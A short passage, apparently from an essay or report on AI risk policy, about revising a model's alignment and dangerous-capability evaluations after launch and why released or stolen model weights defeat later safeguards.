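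Developers already revise some of their published results after a launch. On September 22, 2026, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added Astra's scores on updated alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. Retesting hacking and weapons capabilities on a similar schedule would require new elicitation methods as well as new questions, because rerunning the old agent would mostly reproduce the old score.

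None of this works once a developer has published a model's parameters, or someone has stolen them. Anyone with a copy can keep fine-tuning the model and building scaffolds for it, and the developer cannot add safeguards or take it back. The margin then has to cover everything people may invent for as long as they use the model.
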